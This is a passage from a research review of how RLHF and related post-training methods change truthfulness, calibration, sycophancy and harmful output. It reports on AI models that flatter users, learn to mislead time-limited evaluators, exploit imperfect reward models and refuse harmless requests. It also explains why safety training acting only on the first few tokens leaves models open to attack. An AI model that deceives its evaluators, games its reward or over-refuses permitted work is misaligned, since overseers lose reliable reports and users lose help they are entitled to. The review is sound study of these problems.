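| DPO, more accurate over less accurate biographies from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies with retrieval over those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

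Fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies made the model slightly less accurate. The difference between the two SFT models is only 2.2 points on 183 test subjects, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But DPO lowered accuracy far more than imitation had when the preferred biographies came from the system with retrieval. It improved accuracy modestly when both biographies in a pair came from the model's own memory. The contrast between imitation and feedback is therefore a little too simple. Training seems to help when it rewards answers that the model can produce from its own knowledge. Standard reinforcement learning does this automatically because it scores what the model itself writes, while DPO does it only if the developer chooses the pairs carefully.

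### Can careful fine-tuning teach abstention?

Kang and colleagues' results with well-placed labels suggest that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model when to abstain. *R-Tuning* (2023) also used this kind of training and reported better calibration and higher accuracy on the questions the models attempted.

Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were ones the model did not know, and changed the answers to those questions to "I don't know". The original model answered every question and got 43% right. The new one answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36, and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22. Losing 7 right answers to avoid 35 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. Longer training did not reduce the new model's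 accuracy on the questions it answered.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the best direct comparison with preference training in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*. They asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B each TriviaQA question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. They then trained the model to answer the known questions and abstain on the others. Their "truthful rate" is the share of questions on which the model either answers correctly or abstains when it should.

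| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| PPO with a reward model | 76.5% | 65.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the gain on TriviaQA and did better than DPO and PPO on the unfamiliar set, Natural Questions. But it made the model too cautious. The model answered only 29% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, against 39% with DPO, and abstained on another 19% that it should have been able to answer. Preference training made the model answer more often. Cheng and colleagues think this is also why preference training did worse on Natural Questions, where the model could answer far fewer questions correctly.

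These results disprove the strong claim that only reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain, but they weaken the reasoning behind it less. Goldberg assumed that the developer doesn't know what the model knows. Cheng et al. and Gekhman et al. determined what their models knew by sampling the models' answers and checking them against an answer key. A reward would use the same information, so fine-tuning of this kind is close to a single round of feedback.

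Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama without that step, using labels built from the knowledge of two other models. Its correct answers fell from 29% to 18% with one set of labels and 9% with the other, and it withheld far more answers that it knew. Some of this may be due to the larger number of "I don't know" labels in those sets, but it is what the imitation argument would lead us to expect.

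More recent papers describe practical limits. *KARL* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning tends to teach fixed patterns of abstention that carry over poorly to new subjects, and that developers must rebuild the labels for every model, which takes considerable resources. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that abstention training can leave a model either too cautious or still hallucinating. Researchers continue to work on supervised methods. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies fine-tuning data matched to the model's knowledge, and tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, such as ones about invented concepts, while still answering the rest.

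Long answers are a bigger obstacle for imitation. A biography may contain twenty claims, of which the model can get twelve right, and "I don't know" is the wrong response to the whole request. To teach the right response by imitation, someone would have to write a version for that particular model with only those twelve claims. Training with a reward for each correct claim and a penalty for each wrong one doesn't require anyone to write that version.

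### What the grader has to detect

This explanation assumes that the grader notices errors. The TriviaQA experiments had an answer key, but RLHF relies on labelers and a reward model trained on their comparisons. Schulman described the standard set by human approval as "what's convincing, what sounds right". Labelers may lack the information to check a claim. According to The Decoder, comparisons also show only which answer someone preferred, not how much better it was.

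The Bradley–Terry model from the previous section shows how unnoticed errors lower the threshold for answering. Suppose labelers prefer a right date to "I don't know" 90% of the time, but prefer "I don't know" to a wrong date only 60% of the time, because few of them check. The hidden score for a right date is then log 9, or 2.20, above the score for "I don't know", and the score for a wrong date is log 1.5, or 0.41, below it. If we set abstention to 0 and rescale so that a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer loses only *c* = 0.18. The model should then answer whenever it is more than 16% sure. If labelers preferred the wrong date to "I don't know" more than half the time, *c* would be negative and guessing would always score higher than abstaining.

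The reward model adds errors of its own. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct, the reward model generally gave unfamiliar answers high scores, whether or not they were true. When all the unfamiliar examples were incorrect, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores. They argue that overly high scores do more harm, because they teach the language model to add false claims, while overly low ones mostly teach it to leave claims out.

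Researchers trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, using reward models to give +2 for each correct claim and −3 for each wrong one. One reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and greatly overrated claims about obscure subjects. The other learned from texts written by its own base model. Because that base model was usually wrong about unfamiliar subjects, the reward model learned to give claims about them lower scores. Reinforcement learning with this more cautious reward model produced far fewer false claims than supervised fine-tuning, and at least as many true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

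An automated fact-checker labeled the data for both reward models. The experiment is good evidence that feedback can reduce hallucination in long answers when the grader catches most of the errors. Labelers who compare whole answers for general quality will catch fewer errors, so ordinary RLHF will probably reduce hallucination less.

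## How much did RLHF improve truthfulness, and where did it make it worse?

OpenAI tested GPT-3, a version of it after supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT on the same tasks, so the results show how much truthfulness improved and at which stage of training. RLHF brought a large gain on one measure but undid part of the gain from supervised fine-tuning on another.

### Two measures of InstructGPT

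In closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs on these tasks and 21% of InstructGPT's. Summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text accounted for only about 9% of customers' prompts, so the result covers a small part of what people used the model for.

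The other measure is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. A stricter score counts only answers that are both truthful and informative.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA result in two ways that seem to conflict. In their introduction, they write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. This fits the figures of 22.4% for GPT-3 and 41.3% for InstructGPT in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's post announcing the models. In their results section, they call the gains "small but significant", referring to ratings by people.

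The improvement in automatic scores depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt contained only questions and answers, language models trained as judges scored the largest GPT-3 at 25.1% and InstructGPT at 68.9%, a 2.7-fold improvement. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the scores were 24.2% and 31.5%, a 1.3-fold improvement. The human ratings probably deserve more weight than either result, because an automatic judge may misread a style of answer that was rare in its training data.

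TruthfulQA includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which biases the comparison against GPT-3. This matters little here, because the gain was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the remaining questions.

### Which stage produced the gain?

The table gives the automatic scores for the largest models with the plain prompt. The pretraining term in InstructGPT's objective rewards the model for predicting ordinary text.

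| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| After RLHF, without the pretraining term | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| After RLHF, with the pretraining term (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, but most of the extra ones contained no information. RLHF produced almost all of the gain in answers that were both truthful and informative. The contrast was sharper with the instruction to be certain, when the supervised model was truthful on 85.2% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 20.6%. The imitation argument would predict this, since the model had learned phrases for declining without learning when to use them.

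Adding the pretraining term reduced truthfulness. The drop was largest in the smallest model, where the stricter score fell from 52.4% to 28.5%. One likely reason is that ordinary web text contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for.

On closed-domain tasks the order of the two trained models is reversed, with the supervised model hallucinating less than InstructGPT. OpenAI's post gives hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised model and 17.2% for InstructGPT, slightly below the 21% given for InstructGPT in the paper. These numbers support some commentators' conclusion, drawn from a chart in the paper, that RLHF made hallucination worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. For this kind of error, all of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF undid part of it.

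Labelers had the source text in front of them, so they should have been able to catch these errors. They did catch them during evaluation, when they had to fill in a form that included a question about made-up information. In training, though, they ranked whole answers and put helpfulness first, and an answer with a plausible extra detail can look more helpful than one without it. Lin and colleagues found that alignment training in general often leads to more false facts, and they partly blame rewards that favour longer, more detailed answers. If this happened to InstructGPT, labelers needed not only to be able to see an error but also to rank the answer lower because of it.

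### GPT-4 and Llama 2

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at TruthfulQA, and that the large improvement came after RLHF. For example, the RLHF model answers that you can teach an old dog new tricks, contrary to the proverb. On multiple-choice exams, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average. These results suggest that RLHF added little knowledge and mainly made the model more likely to choose the truth over a popular misconception.

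OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. Its best-known factuality result, that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal tests, also can't be credited to RLHF alone, because the two models differ in much more than RLHF.

*Llama 2* (2023) compares Meta's pretrained models with the finished chat models, which had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The share of truthful and informative answers rose from 33% to 57% for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and from 50% to 64% for the largest (70 billion). Instruction-tuned versions of Falcon and MPT, two other open models with 7 billion parameters, had no RLHF and gained only 2 points and 1 point respectively. This suggests that RLHF helped, but Llama 2's larger gains may instead come from better demonstrations in Meta's supervised fine-tuning.

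Part of Llama 2's gain may come from stock phrases. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) reran the test on the smallest model and printed some of the answers that an automatic judge marked correct. They include "I'm just an AI, I don't have personal opinions or experiences". Others are real corrections, such as saying there is no scientific evidence that your nose grows when you lie.

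*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives a stronger reason to question how much of the credit RLHF deserves. It fine-tuned Meta's earlier 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model by imitation alone.

| Training data | Informative | Truthful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 85.8% | 45.2% | 31.2% |
| Mix of human-written datasets | 98.0% | 42.2% | 40.4% |
| Conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared | 86.8% | 76.6% | 63.5% |

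Training LLaMA on human-written answers made it more forthcoming and slightly less truthful. Training it on ChatGPT's answers doubled the stricter score, which is about as much as RLHF achieved elsewhere. Because ChatGPT had itself been through RLHF, this shows that a second model can acquire much of the benefit by copying, not that RLHF is unnecessary. The gain is easier to understand for misconceptions than for obscure facts, because LLaMA had probably seen the misconceptions corrected in pretraining.

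RLHF did not always raise TruthfulQA scores. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested several models on a multiple-choice version with four or five options per question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across all the models and both PPO and DPO, and supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop. The format may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's and Meta's results, since multiple choice gives no credit for a careful or evasive reply. The preference data probably matter too, because OpenAI told its labelers to consider truthfulness, while general-purpose preference data may not reward it.

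### Agreeing with the user

People who compare answers may prefer the one that agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's view even when that view is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy on four kinds of task. In one task, the user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

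"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human preferences contribute to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In about 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for RLHF, an answer that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to win, other things being equal, although truthful answers also had an advantage. The paper also tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states a misconception. The model scored a sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Adding an explanation to the correction made this much less common, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

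The reward model therefore rewarded explanation and agreement as well as truth, and a short true answer provided neither explanation nor agreement. But RLHF is not the only cause of sycophancy. The model that Sharma and colleagues followed through training was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why sycophancy persists. It describes a system that chooses its actions on the assumption that approval and accuracy are the same thing. If the system flatters users and they approve, the approval confirms that assumption, and the system has no reason to change. Depending on the rewards, it either settles into sycophancy or cycles between sycophantic and honest behaviour. The paper analyses hallucination in much the same way. The theory assumes a system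 that learns about its environment and then picks the best action, which is quite different from how PPO adjusts a language model. Its useful point is that stronger rewards may not help if the feedback records only approval.

### Convincing the evaluator

A model can also win approval by making its wrong answers harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and compared these judgements with known answers.

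RLHF made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 points on the programming task. The models became misleading as an unintended side effect of a standard kind of RLHF.

A simple calculation shows why training would move in this direction. Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If they become 24 points more likely to accept the wrong answers, overall approval rises by 12 points with no gain in accuracy. To get the same rise through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 80% of the time. On hard problems it may not be able to improve that much, but it can still learn to present its answers more persuasively.

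The time limit matters because evaluators with an afternoon and a set of tests for each program would presumably have caught more errors. But labelers who produce training data also work quickly, and the problems developers most want help with are often the hardest to check.

### When the reward stops tracking quality

Even if labelers made no mistakes, the reward model would only approximate their judgements. The more strongly training optimises for a high score, the more it favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

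"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because measuring overoptimization with people would have required an enormous number of ratings. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on the large model's preferences, and language models were then trained to raise the smaller models' scores. During that training, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's rose at first and then fell.

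For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in the large model's score roughly followed

gain = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain is greatest when log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. It is back to zero when log *d* = *a*/*b*, which is e times as far in *d*, or about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. Past that point the trained model is worse than the one it started from. Larger reward models and more comparisons postponed the decline.

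Human ratings of InstructGPT followed a similar pattern. Ouyang and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, and people rated the resulting models poorly at both 0 and 2 and highest at about 0.01 to 0.02.

Both experiments measured a judge's view of overall quality, not truth. They are relevant to truthfulness because answers can easily score higher by being more confident, longer or more detailed without being more accurate.

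### Loss of calibration

The GPT-4 report also contains the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and treated the probability the model assigned to each option as its confidence in that option. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

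The usual summary of such a comparison is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups *B_m* by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ (|*B_m*|/*N*) · | accuracy(*B_m*) − confidence(*B_m*) |

*N* is the total number of answers. A model that is 90% confident on every question and right on 70% of them has an error of 0.2. For GPT-4, the error rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

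The exact solution of the RLHF objective suggests how this could happen. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them a probability of 60%. If the model is well calibrated, that answer is right in 60% of such cases. Suppose also that the reward model scores that answer one point higher than the other, whether or not it is right, because it sounds more plausible. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by e², or 7.4, and the probability rises to 92%. The answer is still right only 60% of the time. The comparisons don't correct this, because labelers see the answer but not the probability the model gave it.

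A poorly calibrated model's confidence can still help identify its errors. If training inflates every confidence in the same way, the answers with the lowest confidence are still the most likely to be wrong, and a developer can map the inflated numbers back to realistic ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that the confidence an instruct model states in words, which is the only kind users see, is sometimes better calibrated than its probabilities.

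Their position paper holds that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. It presents no new experiments, and for this claim it cites the GPT-4 report from three years earlier. Newer evidence from developers is hard to come by. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none gave calibration results. The effect may well persist in current models, but developers have not published the figures that would show it. (Outcome rewards can harm calibration too, for reasons of their own.)

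To test one possible cause directly, Sahoo (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt (*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*). The model received +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and +0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident language. Sahoo trained a comparison model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct trivia answers.

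On 1,000 MMLU questions, the calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.103 after sycophancy training. The difference between the original and sycophancy-trained models is well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.38), so the experiment didn't find the collapse that the paper's title refers to. It doesn't rule out a collapse either, because the training was short and the model already tended to resist sycophancy, correcting the planted error in two of the three prompts that Sahoo sampled beforehand. A simple adjustment fitted to 200 of the questions cut the sycophantic model's error on the other 800 from 0.107 to 0.042.

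### Correcting the preferences

If preference training goes wrong because preferences reward errors, correcting those preferences should help. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of DPO called F-DPO. The paper illustrates the problem with a labeler who prefers a fluent answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to a plain "Canberra".

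The researchers started from about 80,000 public preference pairs, judged by both humans and models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer as factual or hallucinated. To create more examples, the researchers had a language model insert plausible errors into factual answers, and they ended up with 45,000 pairs. Wherever the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two.

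They made a second change to the loss. Let *m* be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(β*m*), and F-DPO minimises

−log σ( β(*m* − λΔ) )

Δ is 1 when the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one isn't, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary DPO pushes the model less on a pair once it has learned to favour the preferred answer. Subtracting λ delays this. With λ = 100, the value used in the main results, the push on pairs with Δ = 1 stays strong almost regardless of how far the model has moved.

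The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The starting models were already instruct models.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
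| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO led to less hallucination than ordinary DPO in all seven, and less than the starting model in all but Gemma-2-2B. The most striking result was in Qwen3-8B, where the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, but that isn't typical, and ordinary DPO accounts for about a third of the drop. Qwen3-8B also became slightly less helpful.

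The main weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results. A model trained on those labels may learn to avoid whatever GPT-4o-mini marks as an error, even when the label is wrong. TruthfulQA, an outside check, showed a smaller gain. Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5% on the version with a single correct choice, while its hallucination rate on the experiment's own test fell by a factor of nine.

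The comparison with ordinary DPO is still informative because both methods learn from pairs of answers and neither changes what the model knew beforehand. They differ in whether an error counts against an answer. That difference also explains much of the older evidence. Labelers can usually recognise a popular myth, and RLHF improved answers about myths. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often could not recognise a wrong program in ten minutes, and RLHF improved only how the programs were presented. InstructGPT's closed-domain errors are an intermediate case, since labelers could find them but had been told to prioritise something else.

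## Why does RLHF reduce harmful output, and how deep does the change go?

Harm is in one respect an easier target for RLHF than falsehood. Labelers can often recognize a harmful answer, such as an insult or a plan for a burglary, without looking anything up.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant trained on both kinds of judgement. The researchers told labelers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and labelers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The reward model had the same weakness. In one set of test comparisons, it was confidently wrong three times, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer, such as an explanation of US presidential elections with wrong numbers, to an admission of ignorance.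 It did better on harm, giving significantly lower scores to replies that people had marked as harmful in an outside set of conversations.

Harmful output is also easier to reduce than hallucination because the model can always refuse. A model must know someone's birthday to give it correctly, but to avoid giving bomb instructions it only has to recognise that kind of request and decline. Bai and colleagues think a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on prompts designed to draw out harm.

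Evidence on how well people agree about harm is mixed. *Llama 2* reports an average agreement of 0.92 on the safety of its chat models' answers, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.37 to 0.55 on helpfulness. Part of the gap is probably because few of those answers were unsafe, since agreement fell for models that broke the rules more often. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers whether testers had succeeded in making a model say something bad. Agreement, measured with a different statistic, was only 0.32 on a five-point scale and at most 0.55 for a yes-or-no judgement. Harm is much easier to judge when it is visible in the wording than when it depends on whether instructions would work. Ganguli and colleagues doubted, for example, that labelers without training in chemistry could judge how dangerous a set of drug-making instructions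 was.

### How harmlessness enters the reward

Ordinary prompts rarely lead to harmful answers, so developers pay people to write prompts that do, a practice called red teaming. Bai and colleagues had labelers talk with a model that gave two replies at each turn. The labelers chose the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmful reply in the red-teaming task. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

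Preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained on only one set of preferences did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. Training on a mixture of the two worked, and larger models were less affected by the conflict. Giving the harmlessness data ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and 1.5% in the largest.

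Meta avoided the conflict in Llama 2 by training two reward models, one for each quality. The score for an answer was

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score otherwise.

Under this rule, a bomb recipe gets no reward for being clear. But on Meta's test set, the safety model's 0.15 threshold caught just 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it caught were unsafe. At that rate, almost half of the unsafe answers to untagged prompts would still have received a helpfulness score.

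OpenAI found that after RLHF, GPT-4 still behaved unreliably on requests that the instructions to labelers had not covered well. OpenAI added a second reward, for which GPT-4 itself classified each answer using a written rubric. The categories included a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content and a safe answer. The model earned reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe.

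*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used no human labels for harm. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers, following principles drawn at random from a list of 16, and the researchers fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers. A language model then compared pairs of new answers under similar principles, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at the same level of helpfulness. Using an AI judge is easier to defend for harm than for questions of fact, because the harm is often visible in the text itself.

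Anthropic still uses written principles, set out in *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses. The constitution keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, the rest of the document explains why the model should act in certain ways, whereas the earlier version listed simple principles.

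### RLHF without harmlessness data

InstructGPT was trained with a reward that put helpfulness first, and its toxicity depended on what the prompt asked for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI had models continue snippets of web text, many of them chosen because they were toxic. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output. The advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. It was also no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. A third model, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, was the least toxic, but labelers liked its continuations least, possibly because they were very short or garbled.

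InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions because its labelers had rewarded that. Anthropic's experiments support this reading because they varied the data and kept the method the same. Crowdworkers found it far easier to lead a model into harmful answers when it was trained only on helpfulness comparisons than when it was trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, the helpfulness-only model's automatic harmfulness score on 64 difficult prompts rose during training. RLHF therefore reduces harm only if the comparisons penalise it, and without such comparisons, it can make a model more willing to help with any request.

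### How much did harm fall?

Ganguli and colleagues paid 324 American crowdworkers to attack models of three sizes, with up to 52 billion parameters. The 38,961 attempts covered plain language models, models prompted to be harmless, models that picked the least harmful of 16 draft answers, and models trained with RLHF. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, as measured by a reward model's scores, while the other types showed no trend with size. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because RLHF had trained those models to raise the same score. The attackers' ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The models that chose among 16 drafts were the hardest to attack overall, apparently because they were evasive.

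*Llama 2* contains the most dramatic figures. They give the percentage of outputs that an automatic classifier labeled toxic on ToxiGen, a test of hate speech about different groups.

| Model | Pretrained | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 24.60% | 0.01% |
| Falcon, 7 billion parameters | 14.53% | 7.89% |
| MPT, 7 billion parameters | 22.32% | 16.33% |

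Falcon and MPT improved much less, but as with truthfulness, Meta's demonstrations may account for some of the difference. A separate experiment comes closer to isolating RLHF. Meta held the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and raised the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000. Average safety scores rose sharply and average helpfulness scores stayed level, although Meta used its own reward models to score the answers. Over several rounds of red teaming and retraining, successful attacks by human testers on the smallest model also fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

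A model with a toxicity rate of 0.01% on one test can be toxic more often on another. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models with prompts written with ill intent. Even the lowest toxicity score, from the largest Llama 2 chat model, was 17.9.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. Both models had been through RLHF, so this comparison, like that of the factuality scores, does not isolate its effect.

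Toxicity no longer distinguishes models well. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found fairly low toxicity in most models, with no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones. Preventing models from helping with dangerous requests remains harder, and the main defence is refusal.

### The cost in refusals

Bai and colleagues' early models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The data also contributed. Labelers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the model learned from the comparisons what to avoid but not how to reply well to a harmful request.

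A threshold rule like the one for abstention also applies to refusals. Suppose that helping with a harmless request earns 1 point, helping with a harmful one loses *c* points, and refusing earns 0. If the probability that a request is harmful is *q*, helping has the higher expected reward only when *q* is below 1/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 9, the model should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, even though almost nine in ten requests just above that threshold are harmless. Some over-refusal is therefore the correct response to a heavy penalty. If the training data include no penalty for needless refusals, the incentive to help is even weaker.

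In Llama 2, false refusals became more common as Meta added safety data. The rate stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Small rates matter because most requests are harmless. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were harmful, the model would refuse about 50 harmless requests at a false-refusal rate of 0.05%, and about 1,000 at a rate of 1%.

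Developers reduced needless refusals and evasive answers by changing what they rewarded. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, but the released version suggested duty-free shops. OpenAI had used its models to rewrite forbidden requests as very similar but permissible ones, then checked that GPT-4 did not refuse them. Anthropic's earlier labelers had rewarded evasion, so for *Constitutional AI* the company told evaluators to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The assistant trained on AI feedback was almost never evasive, but with too much training it lectured users or added stock reassurance, telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

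### The first few words

These results measure what models write, and a large change in output can come from a small change in the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and of Gemma, Google's open model, and found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. It makes the model much more likely to open with a refusal, but has far less effect on how an answer continues once the model has started to comply.

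The exact solution of the RLHF objective suggests why. Divide an answer into an opening *o* and a continuation *s*, and suppose the reward depends only on whether the opening is a refusal. Then

π\*(*s*|*x*, *o*) = π_ref(*s*|*x*, *o*)

Training changes how often each opening occurs but not what follows it. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time, and the reward is +1 for refusing and −1 for complying. With β = 0.25, training raises the refusal rate to 99.7%. In the other 0.3% of cases, the model complies exactly as it would have before training.

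Real rewards depend on the whole answer, so the effect should be less extreme. Red teamers found that early versions of Llama 2 would say a topic was inappropriate to discuss and then explain it anyway, and Meta reports that later versions stopped doing this. Still, a model that nearly always refuses at the start produces few half-finished harmful answers during training, so it is rarely trained to stop partway through one. If something gets the model past the opening of a harmful answer, it is then much less likely to stop.

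How shallow the change is depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version and measured how much each lowered the probability of successive tokens in 200 unsafe answers. Staged training had about three times the total effect. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average effect was 9.0, while standard DPO still had an average effect of 3.3.

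The model also keeps the information it would need to stop a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted a marker for the assistant's turn partway through answers and examined the activations there, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. These numbers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers went on. Shallow training seems not to link this information reliably to stopping.

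### A direction for refusal

Harmful prompts are easy to detect from a model's activations. Bai and colleagues measured how far a prompt's activations lay from those of ordinary requests. Ranking prompts by this distance, which required no harmful examples, placed a red-teaming prompt above an ordinary one about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, the figure rose to 94%.

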